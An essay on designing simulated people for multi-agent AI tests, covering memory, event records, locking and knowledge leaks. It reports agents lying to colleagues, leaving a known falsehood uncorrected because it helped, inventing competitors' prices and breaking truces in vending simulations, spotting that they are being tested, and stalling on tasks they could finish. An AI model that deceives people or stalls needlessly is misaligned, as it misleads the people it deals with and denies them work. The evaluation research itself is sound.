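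None of these studies isolates the effect of inconsistent simulated people on agents' suspicion, because each simulation differs from reality in many ways at once. In the known cases where agents reported what made them suspicious, they cited clocks, names, data formats and the purpose of the scenario far more often than anything a person said.

### Agents that suspected a colleague

*Trilemma* also separately counted how often agents doubted each other, using 82 runs with eight open-weight models and a stricter instruction to keep private matters private. A judge model read each agent's full record, including its reasoning, and listed every point at which the agent came to believe or suspect that another agent was being untruthful. It found 187 cases across 60 of the runs. The agent was convinced in 93 cases and suspicious in 94. Agents raised and then dropped another 26 doubts.

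| What the agent doubted | Occasions |
|---|---|
| An account of what people had said or agreed | 95 |
| A claim about the speaker's own situation | 46 |
| A reason that looked like a pretext | 27 |
| Another claim of fact | 14 |
| A selective account | 5 |

The largest group consists of disputes about the record, so it matters most for simulated people. In a typical case, an agent presents a division of work as agreed when nobody had agreed to it. Agents raised 62% of their doubts in Slack, where their colleagues could read them.

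Agents in the runs also checked what they were told. When Alice's agent claimed a scheduling conflict, Carol's agent looked at Alice's free hours and told her which slots would work. In another run, a rule about tossing a coin depended on which message had come first, so two agents checked the timestamps. An agent that does this could easily find two emails in which Dana gives different budgets.

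Agents can only check statements against the information they can see. In one run, Alice's agent posted that Alice had never done a staged rollout (a gradual release of new software), although Alice had told Emily privately that she had done two. Dan's agent quoted the false statement as a reason to keep Alice off Bob's project, and Bob's agent repeated it to Bob. Alice's agent noticed the error within a minute but didn't correct it because it was useful.

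Agents can also notice a by-product of the experiment and give it a social explanation. In one run, Bob's agent told him that Alice and Carol had turned down his project "in almost identical words". One model was writing for both women, and the researchers had given them nearly the same secret. The agent considered whether the women had a personal problem with Bob, and they did have one. In the runs the judge examined, four things repeatedly led agents to doubt a colleague, including a reason that mirrored the other agent's own.

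Even models that rarely suspected a test often suspected their colleagues:

| Model | Agents that suspected a test | Agents that noticed only how the environment ran | Doubts about a colleague, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 4% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 2% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 4% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 36% | 1.4 |
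| Kimi K3 | 2% | 6% | 1.7 |

The last column comes from the runs with the stricter confidentiality instruction, so it is not fully comparable with the others. Still, Kimi K3 suspected a test in only one of its 50 roles but doubted a colleague more than once per run. A model like this seems more likely to blame a contradiction on another agent than on the simulator. That would often have been correct in *Trilemma*, where more than two thirds of Alice's and Carol's agents made false or misleading statements even under the stricter instruction. The judge recorded only what agents believed, so the 187 occasions include an unknown number of false alarms.

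### When the simulator's mistake looks like a lie

Some disputes about the record concerned Mary. According to Dan's instructions, she had refused on Friday to decide who would work on what. Agents became suspicious when another agent cited her as the decision-maker anyway, which was another of the four recurring triggers. In one run with Kimi K3, Bob's agent reasoned that Carol "may be fabricating or misrepresenting a DM ruling to get her way". It then told Alice and Carol to stop applying rules and draw lots.

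Bob's agent could not read Carol's private messages. If Carol reported a ruling that Mary had supposedly refused to give, the agent could not tell whether Carol had invented it or Mary had told two people different things.

Suppose the simulator plays Mary with a separate memory for each conversation. She tells Carol's agent, "Fine, you take the platform review," and tells Dan's agent, "I'm staying out of this." Carol's agent passes on what it heard. Bob's agent compares this with Dan's account and concludes that Carol is lying, and the two agents spend the rest of the run arguing about it. Nobody has run this version of the test, so the outcome is an inference, but each step resembles something agents did in *Trilemma*.

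The evaluators could then draw several wrong conclusions. If they are studying trust, they will see it collapse between two agents that did nothing wrong. If they are studying how well agents detect lies, they may credit Bob's agent with catching one. And if they count lies by comparing each agent's statements with what everyone else heard, they will add a lie to Carol's total.

The deception judge in *Trilemma* partly protects against the last of these errors, because it counts a statement as false only if it conflicts with something the agent had already read. If Carol's agent had seen only Mary's private message, the judge would not mark the agent's report as false. It could do so if the agent had also seen Mary's refusal, even though Mary did make the ruling.

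In *Trilemma*, a simulator fault put a false statement into an agent's messages. In the version with George's meeting request, Bob is free for only one hour of the day, and his agent has to check the calendar before proposing a time. The calendar tool sometimes returned an empty day, so Bob's agent checked as instructed but proposed an hour when he was busy. The researchers found the fault and left the eight affected runs out of their results. Someone who knew Bob's real schedule but didn't know about the fault could have thought his agent was careless or dishonest.

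A short calculation shows when such faults matter most. Suppose Dana gives two agents conflicting answers with probability $x$, and an agent that passes on her answer misreports it with probability $l$. Evaluators see an apparent lie whenever the report differs from what the other agent heard. If the two kinds of error are independent and rarely coincide, the simulator's share of the apparent lies is roughly

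$$\frac{x}{x+l}.$$

If each of Dana's answers is wrong 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, two answers conflict about 4% of the time. Simulator errors then account for a little over a quarter of the apparent lies when agents misreport one answer in ten, and about two thirds when they misreport one in fifty. The same simulator therefore distorts measurements of honest agents more than of dishonest ones, which is a problem for safety tests because they have to be able to recognise honest agents.

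### Suppliers who deal with rival agents

Suppliers in a simulated market have a similar problem. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each have a machine and can undercut one another or make deals, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms.

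If two rivals can write to the same supplier, that supplier is in Dana's position. But the published accounts don't make clear what writes the suppliers' replies, or whether two rivals would reach one supplier with a single memory or two copies that share no memory.

Agents sometimes give each other unhelpful information about suppliers. Claude World, a third-party website, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good ones secret. Agents also mislead suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says Claude Fable 5 falsely told one that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, and that it broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi one.

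In a market like this, an agent has good reason to blame its rival for a contradiction. Suppose a supplier offers one agent cola at 60 cents a can, and that agent tells its rival the price. A second copy of the supplier then asks the rival for 90 cents. The rival will probably conclude that the tip was a trick. Real suppliers also charge customers different prices, so the conflict doesn't necessarily reveal that the market is simulated. But it would make an honest tip look like sabotage, and evaluators could correct this only if they had kept every quote the supplier gave.

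Some agents are not suspicious enough of suppliers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists falling for scam suppliers among that model's failures. Claude World reports that another model, Opus 4.6, appeared to understand that it was playing a game, but does not connect this with anything a supplier had said.

### Ordinary slips

Agents sometimes take an oddity for a human mistake. In one *Trilemma* run, the agents at first treated a colleague's claim to a project as a possible misclick and only later as deliberate. In another, Alice's agent misread a message from Bob and wrongly concluded that Carol had booked a meeting with him. It noticed that the messages did not quite fit and wrote "Confusing but fine" in its reasoning. Because of this error, it then told Carol that her later claim to the other project was probably "a slip rather than a change of mind".

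Nobody has counted how often agents explain a contradiction as an honest mistake, and it would be hard to do from their reasoning. An agent that decides someone misremembered a number has little reason to write about it. The judges in *Trilemma* would also have missed it, since one looked for signs that an agent thought the world was constructed and the other for signs that it thought somebody was untruthful. When an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a contradiction, the agent may have overlooked it, or noticed it and moved on.

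Agents may also be more forgiving of Dana than they were of their colleagues in *Trilemma*, because a busy purchasing manager can be excused for forgetting a budget figure she mentioned once last week. In *Trilemma*, some agents had worked out that assistants were writing on their colleagues' behalf, and an assistant that can search its employee's messages has no good excuse for forgetting what is in them.

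## How should the cast be run: by one model or several, and in what order?

Most of Dana's contradictions come from the prompt used to generate each message. If the prompt leaves out what she told another agent, she may contradict it, and if it includes what the supplier's lawyer said in private, she may repeat it. The simulator's builder therefore has to decide what to include in the prompt each time the model writes for a character, and in what order it writes for the characters.

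The contents of each character's prompt probably matter more than the number of models. In TheAgentCompany, one model played all 17 colleagues, but each colleague's prompt held only that colleague's profile and chat. Seventeen models that were each given the full scenario would probably reveal far more that their characters shouldn't know.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to give one model the whole scenario and let it write for everyone. Petri comes close to this, since one auditor model plays every role. The supplier's lowest price, Dana's budget and Omar's stock levels are all in one prompt, so Dana and Omar are unlikely to disagree about what happened in a meeting. But the prompt also contains everything Dana shouldn't know.

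Evaluators can instead make a separate model call for each person, with only that person's knowledge in the prompt. Dana then can't repeat the lawyer's figure, because the model that writes for her never sees it. The weakness is in whatever nobody wrote down. If one agent asks Dana how long the warranty is and another asks Omar, each call may invent its own answer. (This assumes that all of Dana's conversations share one memory.)

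A coordinator combines the two. It is a program, a model or a mixture of both that has access to the whole scenario and gives each person's model a brief of only what that person has seen and heard. When somebody asks about the warranty, the coordinator can decide the answer once and give it to both Dana and Omar.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One model that knows everything | Conflicting facts, disagreeing witnesses | Knowledge leaks, people who agree too easily |
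| A separate call per person | Leaks from other people's conversations | Conflicting inventions, disagreeing witnesses |
| A coordinator with filtered briefs | Both, as long as the briefs are right | The same error in everyone's brief, leaks through the brief itself |

A brief can leak information in ways that are easy to overlook. "Don't reveal that the supplier would accept $42,000" puts the figure in Dana's prompt. Even "push hard on the price" may give something away if the coordinator chose that advice based on the supplier's limit.

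It is safer to leave the secret out of the model's input. In the experiments on what characters could and couldn't perceive, Zhang found that the leak stopped when the model received only what the character had observed, and the characters could still report what they legitimately knew. Letting the model reason before it answered rarely helped, and the model leaked the secret nearly as much when asked to write the line as the scene's author as when asked to play the character.

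Separate calls also give evaluators more control. *SPASM* (2026), which presents a system for generating conversations between personas, proves that separate calls can reproduce anything a single call can if every role has the same settings. It also notes that more control doesn't guarantee better conversations. Some evaluators now explicitly forbid scripting the whole dialogue in one pass. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does so in its instructions for generating conversations, which have the customer, the agent and the tools take turns.

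### What an all-knowing writer gets wrong

The classic comparison of these arrangements dates from 2024. Zhou and colleagues used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social scenarios and 40 characters in which each character has a private goal. In one scenario, a seller offers an antique chair for $100 and the buyer's goal is to get it for $80. They ran every scenario in three ways:

- One model knew everything and wrote the whole conversation as a script.
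- Two models each played one character and knew only that character's goal and secrets.
- Two models each played one character but could also read the other's goal and secrets. The paper calls these "mindreaders".

Each scenario had five pairs of characters, which made 450 conversations for each model in each arrangement. GPT-4 then scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals.

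| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate role-players | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Role-players who read minds | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One all-knowing writer | 8.44 | 8.40 |

The mindreader results help explain why the script scored highest. Giving the role-players access to each other's minds closed almost nine tenths of the gap between separate role-players and the script for Mixtral, but only a third for GPT-3.5. The rest of the gap must come from something else about scripting, most likely that a single writer controls both sides and can have them agree.

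Human raters also found the scripts more natural. The mindreaders seemed no more natural than the separate role-players, so this advantage had little to do with knowledge. Much of it was probably due to style, since the separate role-players were wordy and repetitive. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations, its turns as a separate role-player shrank to about 15 words, and raters no longer clearly preferred the scripts.

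Two of the scenarios show what is wrong with the all-knowing writer's conversations, despite their better scores. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, and each has a private list of friends. The writer could see both lists, so it had one stranger ask about the right person almost at once. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, compared with 39% when separate models played the strangers. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item. The scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate models.

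The model trained on the scripts picked up their flaws as well as their style. It closed 93% of its deals, apparently by being agreeable, but it barely improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to guess names early, which works only for a writer who has seen the answer.

The agent under test writes its own part, so the simulator can't script a whole negotiation. But if the simulator plays both Dana and the supplier, it may bring them to an agreement implausibly fast. The agent negotiating between them would then get credit for a deal that the simulator arranged.

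GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are long outdated, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. But the cause of the bias remains, because even a much better model that plays everyone has both friend lists in its prompt. *Resonant Minds* (2026), which builds video avatars that talk to each other, still describes leaks as the weakness of this setup. Some current models can avoid revealing a secret in their prompt, but changing the format can undo this. Two open-weight models normally leaked in under 10% of cases beyond what guessing would explain, but this rose above 60% when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene or the description of the character.

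Readers can't always tell which arrangement a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of one well-known simulated town to discover that an early version had scripted its conversations. They propose a "simulation card", a short form on which researchers would state, among other things, what each participant could know. Their study covers only conversations between two people. Dana's simulator also needs memory, larger groups and messages that arrive at any time, all of which they leave for later work.

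### Concordia's game master

The best-documented coordinator is the game master in Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues took the idea from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). In these games, players announce what their characters try to do, and a game master decides what happens and describes what each character notices.

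Concordia's game master is itself a language model with some ordinary code around it. It goes through the same steps for each person's turn:

1. It updates its account of the world, such as where everyone is and how much money they have.
2. It sends the person the part of this account that they could know. They learn their own location, for example, but not everyone else's.
3. It asks what the person does, and the person's model answers with an attempt, such as "Dana approves the order."
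4. It decides the outcome and writes an event statement, a sentence that records what happened.
5. It updates the world again and sends an observation to anyone else who would have noticed.

In the paper's notation, $z_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the attempted action, $p$ is the language model, and $f^e$ and $f^o$ turn the state into a prompt. The event and the observation for person $i$ are then

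$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t), \qquad o^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(z_{t+1})).$$

The game master also keeps what the paper calls grounded variables, which are quantities that code tracks exactly. If Dana's budget were one of them and she had only $48,000, the game master would reject her attempt to spend $55,000, whatever her model had written. Similarly, all the characters' phones share one copy of each app, so two characters can't end up with conflicting versions of the same calendar.

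The second formula is weak because it relies on a language model to decide what each person notices, and the model can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly includes a secret in a brief once in every hundred events. After 200 events, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Most of this risk is avoidable in an office, because code can work out who saw what from an email's recipients, a chat channel's members or a meeting's attendees. Only borderline cases, such as a remark overheard in a corridor, need a model's judgement.

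A later version lets users assemble the game master from interchangeable parts. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons for running such a simulation: to compare AI systems, to tell a good story, or to model the real world. It argues that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. A storyteller may want to let the villain know what happens in the third act, or bend a rule to make a scene more satisfying. An evaluator who starts from a storytelling template may get a Dana who knows too much, because the template is designed to allow it.

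### The human precedent

Emergency services dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In a large exercise, a city's real emergency managers might respond to an imaginary flood. They need to phone hospitals, utilities and neighbouring towns, but most of those organisations aren't taking part, so a small team called the simulation cell answers in their place. One member may play a hospital director on one call and a journalist on the next.

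The cell works from a master scenario events list. In the standard US method, set out by the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, an entry typically gives the time of an event, who delivers it, which player receives it and the response the organisers expect. For instance, at 10:40 a "hospital director" phones the operations centre to report that the generator has failed. If the players miss something that the rest of the exercise depends on, the organisers can send them an extra prompt.

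This resembles a coordinator with several role-players, except that people in one room can correct each other. If a player asks the hospital director how many patients need to move and the list gives no number, the role-player answering as the director can make one up and tell the colleague who plays the ambulance service. Nothing passes between separate model calls automatically, so a simulator needs an explicit step that stores the invented number where the next call can read it.

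A simulator should also keep the list of planned events separate from the record of what has happened, and move an event to the record only when it occurs. Otherwise Dana may again mention the warehouse flood before it happens.

### The event record

The event record is the simulator's single, time-ordered account of what happened in the scenario and who witnessed it. It covers messages, meetings, decisions and changes to files, whether they come from an agent under test or from a simulated person. A few entries from Dana's Monday might look like this:

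| Time | Event | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | The supplier's lawyer tells the contracts agent in confidence that $42,000 would do | Lawyer, contracts agent |
| 10:00 | Dana emails the buying agent that the budget is $48,000 | Dana, buying agent |
| 10:20 | The buying agent forwards Dana's email to the contracts agent | Buying agent, contracts agent |
| 11:15 | Omar emails Dana that the loading dock is closed on Friday | Omar at once, Dana when she opens it at 12:05 |

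Dana should know about two of these events. She shouldn't know the lawyer's figure or that the buying agent forwarded her email. If the simulator gave her model the whole record, she might greet the contracts agent with "As you saw in my email", even though she never emailed that agent.

The last entry shows why each witness needs their own time. Let $w_p(e)$ be the moment at which person $p$ learns of event $e$, with $w_p(e)=\infty$ if they never do. What the person could know at time $t$ is then

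$$K_p(t)=\{e : w_p(e)\le t\}.$$

At noon, Dana can still promise the scheduling agent a Friday delivery without contradicting anything she knows, but ten minutes later she can't. A real person might forget or misremember part of $K_p(t)$, but anything a simulated person knows beyond it is a knowledge leak.

### Two messages, three seconds apart

Even a perfect record doesn't keep a simulated person consistent if two model calls read it at the same moment. Suppose Dana has $9,000 left for installation and training. The buying agent emails her about the installation, and three seconds later the scheduling agent messages her about the training. The simulator handles both messages at once, so both calls read that she has $9,000 left.

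| Time | Email with the buying agent | Chat with the scheduling agent | Money left, according to Dana's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | "Installation is $6,000. Shall I approve it?" | | $9,000 |
| 10:02:12 | A model call loads Dana's memory | | $9,000 |
| 10:02:14 | | "The training course is $5,000. OK to book?" | $9,000 |
| 10:02:15 | | A second call loads Dana's memory | $9,000 |
| 10:02:19 | | "Yes, book it." | $4,000 |
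| 10:02:24 | "Yes, go ahead." | | $3,000 |

Dana has now promised $11,000 out of $9,000. Both answers were reasonable given what each call had loaded, so improving her persona or the model would not have prevented this. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first.

The last column shows a second fault. The email call subtracted $6,000 from the $9,000 it had loaded and saved $3,000, overwriting the $4,000 that the chat call had saved five seconds earlier. Dana's memory now has no record of the training course. If the contracts agent asks her how much is left, she will confidently give a wrong figure.

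How often this happens depends on how busy Dana is. Suppose five agents each write to her at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and a reply takes ten seconds. The chance that another agent writes while she is answering is $1-e^{-4/60}$, or about 6%. Many simulations squeeze a working day into an hour or less. If each agent writes once a minute, the chance rises to 49%. It may be higher in practice, because agents tend to react to the same events, such as the end of a meeting or an announcement to the whole company. Most overlapping messages do no harm, because they won't concern the same budget.

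No published study seems to have counted such clashes, but Concordia's developers clearly encountered them. Simulated people in Concordia normally act one after another in a random order, even when the clock treats their actions as simultaneous. Letting them all act at once is optional and makes the simulation much faster, but Vezhnevets and colleagues say "Use at your own risk" and warn that it often leads to inconsistencies.

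### One reply at a time

The remedy is to finish one of Dana's replies before starting the next. Each simulated person gets a queue for incoming messages and a lock, which is a marker that lets only one process at a time write for that person. A reply then takes six steps:

1. The simulator takes the next message from Dana's queue and closes her lock.
2. It loads what she knows at that moment.
3. The model drafts her reply.
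4. The simulator adds the reply to the event record, with its time, channel and recipients, and marks it as unsent.
5. It sends the message and marks it as sent.
6. It opens the lock.

In the example, the email call now finishes first and records that $6,000 is gone. Only then does the chat call start. It reads that $3,000 is left and can write, "Not at five, I've got three left after installation. Is there a shorter course?" The scheduling agent waits about ten seconds longer than before.

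The lock has to stay closed from the second step to the fifth. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior*, Chu, Terhorst and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 11 people who act in parallel, with a lock on each person's memory and another on each location. The memory locks stop two processes from changing the same memory at once. But if a lock like this opens while the model is writing, both of Dana's calls can still load the same $9,000, one after the other, and she overspends as before.

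Recording a reply before sending it protects against a crash. If the simulator sends first and then fails, the buying agent has a promise that Dana doesn't know about. If it records first and fails before sending, it can send the recorded message when it restarts. Each message needs a unique number so that the mail system can discard duplicates. Chu and colleagues likewise store a commitment in memory as soon as it comes up in conversation. In one example, David remembers that Lisa suggested coffee and agrees to meet her at nine.

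A lock for each person slows the simulation down much less than a single queue for everyone, because Omar can answer while Dana is busy. But a meeting requires the locks of everyone present. If one process holds Dana's lock and waits for Omar's while another holds Omar's and waits for Dana's, both will wait forever. The usual solution is for every process to take locks in the same order, such as alphabetically by name.

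### Replies that fit the calendar

The queue puts Dana's answers in order, but it doesn't account for when she would be free to write them. If she is in a meeting with the contracts agent from 10:00 to 10:45, a detailed email at 10:02 looks strange. The simulator can check her calendar and hold the message until she is free, or let her type a quick "in a meeting, will look after" and deal with the request later.

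The delay must come before the model loads Dana's memory. If the simulator drafts her email at 10:02 and holds it until 10:50, and she agrees at 10:30 to cancel the installation, her email will approve the installation 20 minutes after she agreed to cancel it. If the simulator waits first and drafts the reply at 10:50, the cancellation is already in the record. The message about training has also arrived by then, so Dana can read both requests before she answers either, as someone who has just sat down at their desk would.

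Delays can also change what the test measures. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied agents acting for customers as they dealt with agents acting for businesses. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If Dana takes 45 minutes to recommend Norvik and a simulated salesman from another firm replies in seconds, the buying agent may choose the other firm just because of the simulator's timing. Evaluators who compare two agents should give both the same calendar and the same rule for delays, and log the delay before each reply.

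If the simulator's clock moves forward with each tool call, as in *Trilemma*, an agent that has nothing to do until 10:45 needs a way to wait. Otherwise, it will check its inbox over and over while Dana's meeting barely progresses.

### One account of each meeting

To stop Dana and Omar from disagreeing about Tuesday's meeting, the simulator can create one account of it and draw both memories from that.

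If an agent under test attends, the simulator has to run the meeting live, one turn at a time, and the transcript becomes the account of the meeting. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025), which generates artificial meeting transcripts, shows how this can work with a larger group. Each participant is a separate model instance with limited knowledge, and they speak one at a time. Any participant can propose ending the scene, which ends if more than half agree. A "director" model then reviews the scene and asks for corrections if it finds contradictions, missing topics or overly formal language. The director can request a new version because nobody outside has seen the old one. In a live test, the agent hears each turn as it happens, so any check has to come before the turn is delivered.

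If no agent attends a meeting, the simulator can skip the dialogue and write a short account of the decisions, the reasons for them, who objected and who left early. An all-knowing writer is a reasonable choice here. Zhou and colleagues objected that such a writer makes negotiations unrealistically easy, but in this case the evaluators may want to set the outcome in advance anyway.

Each attendee's memory then comes from the parts of the account that cover when they were present. If the account lists two deliveries, in May and June, Dana and Omar both start out remembering two deliveries. If Omar left before the decision, he should say he doesn't know what was decided, or that he heard about it from Dana. The evaluators may still want him to misremember the month, but then the mistake is in the record, so they can tell it apart from a fault in the simulator.

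### Workplaces with records but no replies

Two recent workplace tests already implement much of this. In AutoBuddy-Bench, Chen and colleagues gave the entries in the company graph periods of validity, so a program can query the company's state on any date. To produce one employee's inbox for 15 September, the program takes what existed that day and applies the access lists, which is close to computing $K_p(t)$.

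Order matters here too, even though the history is finished before the agent starts. The builder has 22 stages, and three of them run twice because they need something that a later stage produces. For example, changes in headcount depend on wage figures from the ledger, so the builder generates events again once the ledger exists. It rejects the whole company if it can't tie a document that a task relies on to an exact revision and its underlying data.

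Hua and Lian add a log in WorkWorlds. Agents can change some company systems during a task, and the log records every change in order. Replaying it shows whether the company ended up in the correct state. Evaluators of Dana's agents could use such a log to find out what she knew when she approved the training course. Hua and Lian also tested the WorkWorlds filters by planting six violations in a public sample company, including an approval record from the future and quality records in an operations employee's files. The checks caught all six.

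Neither test has colleagues who reply. Hua and Lian say that their environment was not interactive and that nobody else changed any files during a run. In AutoBuddy-Bench, an agent can email a colleague, but Chen and colleagues don't describe anything that would reply. The lack of replies affects the scores of cautious agents. GPT-6 Luna stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 55% of the tasks it attempted, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 41%, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chen and colleagues count these stops as failures because the agents already had enough information to finish.

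One of these failures closely resembles a contradiction between channels. A colleague emailed a request to send every unsent invoice of $1,500 or more, whatever its due date. On the same day, the same colleague asked in chat for every unsent invoice due before that day. The test's designers meant these as two separate tasks, but GPT-6 Luna took them for one task with conflicting rules. It asked which rule applied, sent no invoices and scored zero on both. Models often made this mistake with requests about the same account, even though the underlying records agreed.

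A live colleague could have cleared this up by asking for both, but would also have brought back the problem of simultaneous messages. These tests avoid that problem because nobody in them answers. Chen and colleagues still met a mild form of it with only one agent at work. The agent carries out one employee's tasks for the day in sequence on the same workspace, and sometimes an earlier task changes the records that a later one depends on. They had to exclude up to seven of the 120 tasks from a run for this reason.

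## How does a simulated person remember what they told each agent?

On Monday Dana emails the buying agent that the scanners will arrive on 12 May, and she tells the contracts agent the same thing in a meeting. On Tuesday the supplier, Norvik, emails her that delivery has moved to 19 May because its haulage firm is about to close. Norvik asks her to keep the reason to herself, and she agrees. She gives the new date to the scheduling agent in chat. On Wednesday morning the contracts agent asks her, "Is 12 May still right? I'm drafting the late-delivery clause."

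A real purchasing manager would probably answer that it's now the 19th, apologise for not mentioning it, and leave out the haulage firm. The model playing Dana can do this only if its prompt contains the new date and some sign that this agent still has the old one. The event record holds both. The simulator has to use that record to build Dana's person memory, which contains the part of the record she can draw on and any beliefs and errors of her own. It then has to choose what to show the model for this reply.

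### The full transcript

The simplest memory is a transcript of everything Dana has written, read or heard, and the model reads all of it before each reply. The transcript includes both delivery dates, with times, so a capable model should see that one replaced the other.

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about long workplace histories. For its benchmark, EverMemBench, a model wrote a year of group chats for five projects at an invented company, about 845,000 tokens per project. Other models answered 2,400 questions, either with a project's whole history in the prompt or with the few passages that one of four memory products retrieved. The table gives the best product's score in each row.

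| Type of question | Gemini 3 Flash, whole history | Gemini 3 Flash, memory product | GPT-4.1 mini, whole history | GPT-4.1 mini, memory product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 97.7% | 69.0% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| Several facts in a chain | 26.5% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| How long something took | 45.0% | 20.7% | 7.0% | 18.0% |
| A rule that has changed | 100% | 90.7% | 42.5% | 51.9% |
| All questions | 72.6% | 59.3% | 37.4% | 42.6% |

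The stronger model did better with the whole history, while the weaker one did slightly better with retrieved passages, perhaps because it missed the relevant passages in a history of a million tokens. Both struggled to chain facts together, mainly because they couldn't find the facts. When Hu and colleagues supplied the right passages, Gemini 3 Flash answered 88% of the chained questions and GPT-4.1 mini answered 98%. Accuracy also fell from 54.5% when a question involved one chat group to 19.7% when it involved three. That matters for Dana, whose statements to three agents are in three different conversations.

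These scores are a poor guide to how often Dana would slip, though, because newer models have replaced both of these and her history is far shorter. If she sends and receives 300 messages during a test, at the benchmark's average of 83 tokens each, her transcript would be about 25,000 tokens, or 3% of one project's. The full transcript is a reasonable choice for a test that covers a few days. Its main weakness is that Dana might reveal something she should keep private, because the email with the new date also mentions the haulage firm's trouble.

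### Running summaries

A running summary is a short text that a model rewrites after each conversation and reads in full before each reply. Dana's might begin, "Buying scanners from Norvik. Delivery 12 May. Order to sign by Thursday." Reading it takes little compute, but the model that writes it has to guess what people will ask later. If Tuesday's version changes the date and doesn't mention who heard the old one, Dana will give the contracts agent the right date without mentioning that she gave a different one on Monday. Mistakes also persist, because each summary starts from the previous one. Once "I'll probably approve it" has become "approved", the summary no longer contains what she said.

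Researchers have mostly tested memory on conversations between two parties. LoCoMo, an early benchmark from 2024, uses conversations between two people that run over many sessions but total only about 9,000 tokens each. In *MemORAI*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several memory designs on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants with longer histories, using the same open-weight model to answer every question.

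| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 33.4% | 50.6% |
| Running summary | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Search for similar passages | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| MemORAI | 60.2% | 75.6% |

The running summary did worse than the plain transcript on both tests. MemORAI is the researchers' own system, so others need to confirm its large lead. MemORAI keeps messages that contain personal facts, preferences or commitments, summarises the rest, and links each extracted fact to the message it came from. Dana's simulator needs links like these because an agent may quote her exact words back to her.

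People who generate simulated conversations still rely on summaries. Hu and colleagues gave the model that wrote their chats one summary of the past week and another of the past month. In *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a simulated user receives a summary of the facts established in earlier sessions of the same project. After each turn, a judge model also checks which of the user's facts the user has revealed, and the software nudges the user towards the rest. The simulator therefore tracks both what the user knows and what the user has already said. It doesn't need to record who heard each fact because there is only one assistant.

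### A stream of observations

The best-known memory for simulated people comes from Smallville, a village of 25 characters that Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ran on GPT-3.5. The software stores everything a character perceives as a list of short sentences, each with the time it was created and the time the character last retrieved it. Before the character acts or speaks, the software scores every memory $m$ against the current situation $q$:

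$$\text{score}(m)=\alpha_1\,\text{recency}(m)+\alpha_2\,\text{importance}(m)+\alpha_3\,\text{relevance}(m,q).$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a grade from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory forms, such as 2 for cleaning up a room or 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory and the situation are in meaning. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three with equal weights, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories that fit. Researchers still use this kind of weighted retrieval, for example in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026).

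The formula suits a simulated village better than a simulated purchasing department. At the end of an eight-hour test, a memory from the first minute has a recency of $0.995^8$, or 0.96. If it is the oldest memory, rescaling lowers that 0.96 to 0, so a promise made that morning gets the lowest possible recency score. Retrieving a memory also makes it recent again. If Dana has repeated the old delivery date several times, it may outrank the email that corrected it, which she read only once. The formula also does not account for whether a memory is still true or who is asking.

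Some of the characters' mistakes in Smallville would cause problems in a test. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the local election closely, even though he had heard that Sam was standing. Tom remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure there was a party. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her.

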